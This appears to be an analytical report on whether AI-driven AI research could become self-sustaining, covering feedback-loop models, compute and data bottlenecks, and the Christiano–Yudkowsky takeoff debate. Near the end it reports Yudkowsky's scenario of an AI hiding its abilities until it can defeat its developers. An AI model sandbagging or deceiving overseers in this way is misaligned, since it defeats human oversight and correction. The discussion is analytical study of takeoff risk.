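In Jones's model, research effort comes from outside. If AI does some of the research, better methods lead to more capable models, which add to the research effort and lead to still better methods. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency increases research effort by k% in this way. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × k percent, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β percent. Growth therefore speeds up if λ × k is greater than β, or equivalently if (λ/β) × k is greater than 1.

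Cunningham and colleagues split k into two parts, which gives their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

All three factors are elasticities, and their product can be called the loop strength. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if people, chips and other outside inputs stayed fixed, β were 1, and the first doubling took a year.

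| Loop strength | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 0.56 | 12, 16, 22, 30 |
| 0.9 | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

Whether crossing the threshold causes a hard takeoff depends on how fast the process starts as well as on the loop strength. At a loop strength of 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, more than six years would pass before a doubling took less than two months. If automated researchers had already cut the first doubling to one month, the whole sequence would run twelve times as fast and approach its mathematical limit in about eight months.

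### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points. They put the return to research at 1, because they estimate that methods and research effort both grew about threefold a year. They also estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and assume that better methods have the same effect. The loop strength then reaches one if each ECI point adds about 15% to research effort:

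1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold figure Anthropic's staff later reported, each of the 16 points added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Using the unrounded figure of 0.087, the loop strength is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

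### How reliable are the three inputs?

The return to research is uncertain because the growth rates of methods and research effort are both uncertain. Ho's later best guess was that methods improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the loop strength 1.2, which is above the threshold. Ho's full range, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, gives returns from 0.6 to 3.6 and loop strengths from about 0.36 to 2.

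Cunningham and colleagues had good reason to use the lower figure, since it comes from roughly the same period as their data on research effort. Effort has probably grown faster since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year while methods improve threefold, the return is 0.7 and the loop strength is 0.38.

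Economists have had similar trouble in other fields. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied methods for estimating the return to research and applied them to US productivity, the chess program Stockfish and other software. One problem is deciding whose work to count. If a chess program becomes four times as efficient while its team grows 16-fold and the wider field of game-playing AI doubles, the return is 0.5 counting the team and 2 counting the field. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, a technique that owed a lot to research outside computer chess.

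Erdil and colleagues found that the available measures of research effort often explained progress no better than a model in which effort had no effect. Research clearly does have an effect, so the problem is the data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this study and a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both found that past progress in software would not have sustained itself without an additional feedback loop.

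The return to research would matter even more if AI did all the research. Suppose doubling efficiency let the same chips do twice as much research, and a lack of experiments didn't hold the AI researchers back. The loop strength would then equal the return to research. Progress would accelerate with a return of 1.2 and fade with one of 0.8, and the evidence is consistent with both values.

The estimate of how capability affects research effort is the least reliable input. The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and using Kwa's estimate of 2.5 instead would lower the loop strength to 0.37. Both figures describe people's work, which is only part of research effort. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models. Some of the uplift came from running AI much more, so it overstates what better models would add on the same chips.

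The 9% figure is an average, though, and the most recent points probably added more. If all of the uplift had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have added about 19%, and the loop strength would now be 1.1.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating this input by multiplying two numbers. The first is the percentage of extra copies of a model a company would have to run to match the benefit of one more ECI point, which research from 2023 implies is about 15% to 30%. The second is the share of research spending that goes on running AI. By this method, a company would reach the threshold only if that share were at least half, and even the 9% figure would require a share of around 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues think the real share is probably still low. So either the 2023 research is out of date or the fourfold uplift is too high, and quite possibly both.

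The effect of efficiency on capability is easier to measure, but the 6.5 may be too high. At that value, the ECI should rise by about 17 points a year if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold. The best score has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and by 6 a year before that. This is a rough check, because the record-setting models' compute may have grown more slowly than average. The assumption that methods and compute are interchangeable is a more serious problem. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a company with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from them.

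### How progress can double without sustaining itself

A loop strength below one can still speed up research a lot. Suppose people find an improvement that raises efficiency by 1%. With a loop strength of 0.56, the better AI eventually adds another 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.32%, and so on, with the total approaching 2.3%. This resembles Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor with too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, where each neutron from outside still sets off a limited series of others.

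The same result follows from the growth rates. Let g be the steady growth rate of efficiency, h the growth rate of research effort from outside sources such as hiring, and r the return to research. Training compute stays fixed, and the elasticities stay constant. Research effort then grows at h from outside and at k × g because of better AI, so:

g = r × (h + k × g)

The loop strength x is r × k, which gives:

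g = r × h ÷ (1 − x)

Without the loop, growth would be r × h, so the loop multiplies it by 1/(1 − x). For a loop strength x of 0.56, this factor is about 2.3. If training compute also grows at a steady rate, the loop multiplies the growth of effective compute by the same factor. Progress in AI could therefore run at more than twice its old pace for years while depending entirely on outside inputs. If companies stopped hiring and adding chips, progress would slow.

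The speedup also builds gradually. In the simple case where λ = β = 1, with outside effort tripling each year and training compute fixed, methods would improve 1.6 times as fast one year after the loop began, 2.0 times after two years and 2.2 times after three.

### What METR's finding adds

About seven weeks after the calibration appeared, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If AI caused the whole speed-up and the new pace had already settled, the loop strength would be 0.5, close to the September figure. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, would imply a loop strength between 0.23 and 0.67. The doubling alone is therefore not evidence that AI research has become self-sustaining.

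It doesn't rule that out either, because the pace may not have settled. In the simple case above, a loop strength of 0.75 would double the pace after one year and eventually quadruple it. A loop strength of exactly one would double the pace after about eight months, and the pace would then keep rising for as long as outside effort kept growing. The two cases look alike at first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and one of their forecasts assumes that the figure was only 1.2 in May. If so, the pace was still rising quickly in November.

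They also argue that each ECI point must now add more uplift than before, and a rough calculation supports them. Kwa's estimate that uplift was 2.5 in the spring implies that each point had added about 6% since early 2025. Cotra's estimate for October was about ten, four times as much. If Claude Fable 5.2 is a fair stand-in for Anthropic's best model that month, the ECI had risen about 13 points since Mythos Preview, so each point added about 11%. The loop strength would then have risen from 0.37 to 0.7, and another increase like that would take it past one.

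Cotra's figure isn't independent evidence because it derives from METR's finding that the pace had doubled. It also covers only researchers' labor, so the effect on total research effort was smaller. Lifland and colleagues extend the rising uplift per point in a straight line and project that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will arrive between July and December 2027. The direction seems right, but a line through so few uncertain estimates is weak evidence for a date.

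Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each part of the loop separately. He now thinks rising capability adds much more research labor than he had expected, but he has only slightly changed his view of how far extra labor can make up for limited compute. METR's result is evidence against the extreme view that labor barely helps without faster growth in compute, though compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

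Davidson also answers people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If AI labor wasn't the reason progress sped up, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless hiring or growth in experimental compute also sped up. That higher return would strengthen a different part of the loop. This is a good point, but it matters for the future only if the higher return lasts. If Anthropic was mainly catching up on reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, it can't repeat that unusually large gain. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way".

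### Growth spurts

The loop strength can also change as AI improves. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would end when it fell below one.

Suppose that training a model has two necessary steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI halves the compute used by the second step three times, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, and it can never fall below 50. At first, cutting the second step's compute by 1% reduces the total by 0.5%, but after three halvings it reduces the total by only 0.11%. The strength of the feedback loop could therefore start above one and soon fall sharply. Some methods also have a ceiling. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

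In a METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human improvements cost much more at first, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, but their returns diminished more slowly.

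That result matters for a second feedback loop. Better methods can make models need less computing power as well as perform better, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop were too weak to do so. But extra AI researchers add little if they all run out of good ideas at the same point. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run, though, and a more capable model might keep finding improvements for longer.

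### Acceleration in easily checked tasks

To sustain the loop, AI needs only the narrow abilities that help improve AI. Research agents might become very good at optimizing code while improving much more slowly at broader work, such as managing a project or judging which problems are important.

In that case, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while growth in broad capability slowed. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 10 and 8 months, but raise a measure of broad capability by 4, 2 and 1 points. Growth in broad capability would then fall from a third of a point per month to an eighth. This could happen if broad skills depended on data that better methods couldn't replace, such as experience of how projects turn out over several years.

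METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it is much better evidence of narrow acceleration than of broad. But narrow acceleration might soon lead to broad acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI working only on benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Narrow progress might also never produce such a breakthrough, and the research loop itself could then stall.

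### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures whether an extra gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain later:

reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure ÷ frontier hardening

Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity. Operational closure is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. Frontier hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. With constant elasticities, the reproduction number equals the loop strength.

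A company could cross the threshold without a smarter model by improving operational closure. Suppose the recursive gain is 2 and hardening is 1, but staff can use only 30% of the benefit because they can't review the AI's ideas fast enough. The reproduction number is then 0.6. If better review doubles that share, the number rises to 1.2. Buying more chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, at least in Burtsev's simplest model. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification, and a company could pass the threshold before its progress looked unusual.

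The time between model generations limits how fast AI-driven progress can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model, the extra progress can grow by at most about 50% every six months. Adding researchers can't raise this limit unless they shorten the cycle. For AI to take off within weeks, improvements would have to feed back into research within days or weeks, or each cycle would have to produce an enormous gain.

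Burtsev also models amplification that eventually stops. In his main example, ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach, and hardening is 2 ÷ (1 − ability). The reproduction number is the gain that survives the pipeline divided by hardening. If that gain stays at 5, the reproduction number is 2.5 today and 1.25 halfway to the limit. Amplification stops at an ability of 0.6, where the number reaches 1, and by 0.8 the number is down to 0.5. A new approach could move the limit and restart amplification, but nobody knows where the current limit is.

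The reproduction number of the whole industry can be higher than that of any company in it. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published methods, former staff and shared tools, the combined number is 1.1. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. This would be a shared takeoff of the kind Hanson expected, and a study of one company could miss it.

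## Could a shortage of computing power stop a software-driven acceleration?

A shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration if extra research labor can't make up for a lack of experiments. Nobody has reliably measured how well labor can replace experiments. Testing ideas takes chips, so a company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers but no new chips might have far more ideas than it could test. The researchers could waste less chip time by planning their experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

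### How far can labor replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a formula like this one:

pace of research = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here E is experimental compute and L is research labor. Both are set to 1 today, and each has a weight of one half. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

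Suppose a company gets ten times as much labor and no more compute. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the pace is the average of 1 and 10, or 5.5. At an elasticity of 1, the pace is the square root of E × L, or about 3.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Unlimited labor would remove only the 0.05, so the pace in this last case could not exceed 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
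|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be so high that it would hardly matter at first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites economic estimates equivalent to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times today's pace. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If labor had a weight of three-quarters instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4 times today's pace.

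A fixed supply of chips can prevent a self-sustaining acceleration even when it sets no ceiling on the pace of research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model the case where AI fully replaces human researchers but the supply of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 1, the return to research is multiplied by labor's weight. GovAI cites central estimates of that return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. Equal weights would halve it to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the 1 needed to sustain an acceleration, so research would jump to a faster pace and then gradually slow.

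If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is above 1, the full return to research effort counts and progress could keep accelerating. Below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became so much easier to find that even a human team of fixed size would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

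Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then compared changes in research compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute.

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose. One would expect this if compute and staff were substitutes, since the share would have fallen if they were complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute makes a company use about six times as much of it per employee.

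But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer realistic experiments as the main training runs get bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to those runs. Each of these experiments has become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on them, as one would expect if the experiments were essential. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

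There is some reason to prefer the second model, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer so much if size didn't matter. But the data for the second model are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices.

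The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates based on job postings and salary websites. The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

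Later evidence suggests that the one-third ratio was badly wrong, at least if "training" means producing the models companies release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. Press reports had divided the total into training and research, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how it distinguished the two, so Epoch AI combined them and estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

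The same pattern appeared at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

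These figures show that experiments are valuable to AI companies, but not how many experiments a company could do without. A company that spends 90% of its research compute on exploration would struggle with a compute shortage if every run were essential, but it could gain a lot if better researchers could avoid half of the runs.

### Can researchers use fewer or cheaper experiments?

Forethought argues that AI research depends much less on compute than economic estimates imply. Those estimates come mostly from industries such as manufacturing, where a factory can't replace its machines with better thinking. AI researchers could make up for limited compute by choosing more promising ideas, designing experiments that answer several questions at once, and stopping a run as soon as it looked likely to fail. They could also improve a finished model with better tools and instructions, which takes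 little compute.

Better researchers may also help in ways that a larger number of ordinary ones can't. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. The survey was tiny and its question hypothetical, but it does point to the importance of skill, which the simple formula ignores by treating labor only as a quantity.

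Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labor and experiments would then both grow without any new chips. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labor speeds up research by only 1.8 times, but ten times as much of both speeds it up tenfold. This is a strong reply to the argument that compute limits research, because the ceiling exists only if the number of useful experiments is fixed.

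A skeptic can answer that the useful experiments are the ones close to the frontier. Suppose an informative experiment needs 1% of the compute used for a company's largest training run. Better methods make both runs more productive, but the experiment still needs 1% as much compute, so the company can run no more experiments than before. It could study last year's models with less compute, but the results might not apply to this year's. Many past improvements helped more in larger runs, so small experiments would have missed much of their benefit.

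Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress in methods should already have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection. But the leading companies took a growing share of the world's chips during that time, so the number of experiments they could run may have fallen much less. Their total compute for experiments also grew greatly every year, which it wouldn't with a fixed supply of chips.

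The disagreement is about how small an experiment can be while remaining informative, and whether AI can keep making it smaller. With the same computing power, researchers can do ten times as many experiments if each is a thousandth the size of the largest run rather than a hundredth. A reduction like that gives a one-time boost, so to keep accelerating on fixed chips, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller runs. GovAI notes that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and that more research could improve these methods, but describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

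Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. It argues that a shortage of compute would then have little effect early in an acceleration but might stop it later. This seems to understate the early effect, because with 1,000 times the labor, the pace is 32 times today's at an elasticity of 1 but only 10 times at 0.83. Still, a tenfold speed-up, if it lasted, would compress a decade of progress in methods into a year.

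In 2025, Forethought tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance of an intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks, which it defined as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A much smaller acceleration would still be dramatic, so this is not an estimate of the chance that AI greatly speeds up research.

### How much research can AI do on a fixed number of chips?

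Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026) models the first constraint in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, "capability" means the share of research tasks AI can do, and "efficiency" means how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

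Efficiency alone is not enough because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labor makes research only about six times as fast, given the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. Capability alone is not enough either, because the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and AI that can do nearly all of them could still have too little computing power to do much of the work.

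Tadepalli estimated capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure them. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better methods and leaves out the rest, which came from training compute.

Each condition requires a ratio above 1. The ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI roughly 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to supply the effort needed for the next doubling.

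Both ratios are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs represent a spread of weak published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

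The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer the objection that research needs experiments. Including experiments could only make an acceleration harder to sustain, unless efficiency gains also reduced the compute that experiments need. The model also measures past research effort only by the number of staff. Compute has grown faster than staff numbers, with Anthropic's spending on it rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If total research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the efficiency score would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84 and the condition would fail.

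Other omissions could make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It would treat an AI that chose research directions much better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task. Tadepalli also had to combine data from different periods and estimates of annual efficiency growth that range from about 9% to more than threefold. The paper is most useful for identifying what to measure, which is how quickly AI work of a given quality is getting cheaper.

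### Can thousands of agents work together?

Lambert expects AI to speed up its own development but with much of the benefit lost, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential, partly because more AI labor will bring more repetition.

One reason is that thousands of copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Another is that somebody has to find useful work for them. Lambert points out that a researcher can gain a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can be done by splitting it among computers. If 20% of the job has to happen in sequence, ten computers can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make it more than five times as fast.

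A company could reduce this problem by letting agents assign work to each other, but Lambert expects the agents to have the same difficulty. They would also have to wait months for a large training run. GovAI suggests that improving an existing model instead of training a new one might avoid some of this delay, but nobody knows how much.

Lambert also argues that agents are best at improving a single score, while building a leading model requires improving many things at once. In post-training, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He compares today's enthusiasm with that for AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs. AutoML attracted great interest during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, but didn't change his job.

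This comparison is weak evidence about current agents, which can read papers, write code and investigate surprising results. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, with no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which also counts somewhat against Lambert's forecast. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected AI to help most, and he also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. There is little evidence so far for or against his claim that such gains will run out before AI can find the next big change in method by itself.

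Lambert's last reason is that people at AI companies will keep competing for compute and deciding which projects receive it. He considers this a small obstacle. It might matter more if agents proposed experiments costing billions of dollars, since executives would probably want to review those first.

### Could data run short instead?

Even with enough compute, AI may lack the data it needs to become a better researcher. GovAI cites a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has partly solved the data shortage in mathematics and programming. It could also help with AI research, where an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved.

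Much of a researcher's skill is harder to practice this way. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, who believes that nobody has recorded most of what AI developers know about choosing experiments or coordinating large projects. Some of the necessary data don't exist yet because the projects haven't happened. Reed imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks that it would take months to collect enough recordings to start training, and that the first attempt would probably fail. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

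Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for AI companies, sees a similar shortage of people. He told Transformer that if companies try to expand too quickly, "you'll just produce slop." One of his projects, which trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, needs experts in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire.

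Davidson thinks AI researchers could find ways for models to learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so learning faster than today's AI is clearly possible. He also expects a method that works well across many digital skills to work in the physical world, with only a little real-world data to check it. Skeptics doubt this last step. Self-driving cars have taken decades partly because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, and a better learning method wouldn't remove that constraint.

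On the narrower question of software research, Davidson has the better case, because a software-driven acceleration doesn't need TSMC's manufacturing knowledge and AI companies can record their own staff and agents at work. But Reed's point about long projects still applies. An agent can practice a two-hour experiment thousands of times in a month, but it would take a year to learn how a year-long research program turned out. A shortage of data from long projects could keep an acceleration narrow. Data and compute are also partly linked, because generating practice data takes chips. Some guesses put this at around 20% of AI companies' compute.

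### Measuring substitution directly

Historical spending data can't settle the question because companies changed their staff, chips, methods and goals at the same time. Whitfill and Wu plan to use randomized trials instead. In one design, they would give similar research teams the same problem and deadline but randomly chosen compute budgets, then compare how much each team improved a model. A fuller version would also vary the amount of labor. If ten times the labor helped almost as much on a small compute budget as on a large one, compute would be less of a bottleneck than skeptics think.

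Estimating the elasticity of substitution would require large differences in labor. Forethought notes that most economic studies observe ratios of labor to capital that vary by only about a factor of two. In the equal-weights example, doubling labor multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.41 at an elasticity of 1, and by 1.5 with perfect substitutes. Normal variation between teams could easily hide such small differences. With 100 times the labor, output would be multiplied by about 2, 10 and 50, respectively. A company could run an experiment with 100 times as many AI agents, though it could not hire 100 times as many people for one.

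Such a trial would still miss improvements that matter only in very large models. Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by developing methods in small training runs, testing them in progressively larger ones, and recording how many still helped. They could then repeat this with better AI researchers to see whether those needed fewer large tests. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this near the frontier, and every large test would use compute that could have gone to their next model.

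Companies could provide some of the evidence more cheaply by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for detailed figures on experimental compute by research area and over time. They also ask for figures on the inference compute that companies use for research, on which they found no data. If a company's agents did ten times more research while its experimental compute only doubled, that would be a natural test of whether labor can replace experiments, especially if the company also reported how fast its methods improved.

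## Does a record of gradual progress count against a future hard takeoff?

A record of gradual progress counts heavily against the oldest version of a hard takeoff, in which a small team with little computing power builds an AI that takes off by itself. It counts much less against a hard takeoff that starts only once AI becomes good enough at AI research, because people who believe in such a threshold expect fairly ordinary progress before it.

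### Christiano's case for weaker versions first

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and that this version would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims are true, an AI able to double world output in a year would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

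Christiano's test is therefore whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He expected AI that could raise growth to around 50% a year to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could raise it to 100%.

AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, so those cases may not be real. But this record of gradual growth comes entirely from economies that ran on human intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky asks why the old growth curves should continue once people discover a way to make thinking much faster.

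Christiano's prediction about sudden jumps in AI has held up well. Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo as an example of such a jump. Christiano attributed it to the field having been neglected, and said he'd expect far fewer jumps if AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky mildly doubted that AI would attract so much, because he expected regulation to hold back its most profitable uses. Investment was approaching $1 trillion a year by 2026, and the largest jump on the ECI since 2023 equaled only about nine months of progress.

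### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in September 2021, first in a running commentary and then in a long online conversation. He accepted that weaker versions come first but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

His favorite example was human evolution. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could easily have missed a small change that would have made them much better at it. AI companies do try to make their models useful, and they would quickly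 adopt a simple change that made a product ten times better.

This is a good answer, and it makes the chimpanzee analogy fairly weak. But companies can only select for abilities they know how to measure. They have good tests for programming and poor ones for choosing a research direction, so an improvement in research judgment could still surprise them.

The two also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work so smoothly, and that a nuclear reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones is very different from one in which it leads to 1.001. He added that AI might be mediocre at improving itself only a month, or even an hour, before it is great at it.

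Yudkowsky is right that only the second reaction sustains itself, but at 1.001 it takes about 690 generations to double. A nuclear reaction can go through that many quickly, while an AI industry that needed six months per generation would take almost 350 years. Barely crossing the threshold therefore wouldn't cause a hard takeoff.

If AI's feedback loop strengthened slowly, developers would see a large speed-up well before the loop could sustain itself. But if a single new model took the loop's strength from 0.5 to 1.5, past the self-sustaining threshold of 1, they would have very little warning. The important disagreement is therefore about how much stronger the loop gets from one model to the next, which a history of smooth benchmark scores doesn't measure.

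Events since 2021 do count against the idea that the mediocre stage would last only a month. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten suggested that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, was probably already making AI research a little easier. Four years later METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while people still directed the research. AI has clearly been able to do part of the work but not all of it. Yudkowsky could reply that the decisive stage starts only when AI no longer needs those people, and nobody has observed that stage yet.

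He also gave two reasons why people might not notice smooth progress until late. The first was regulation. He thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay the sale of such cars but couldn't delay the disaster in the same way. The second was deception. If an AI's intelligence doubled every six months and it needed to be four times as capable to defeat its developers, it might hide its abilities for a year, during which progress would look unusually slow. Deception can't explain the smooth record of the 2010s, since the models of that time couldn't have planned it, but it becomes a more serious possibility as models improve.

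### How much should the record change anyone's mind?

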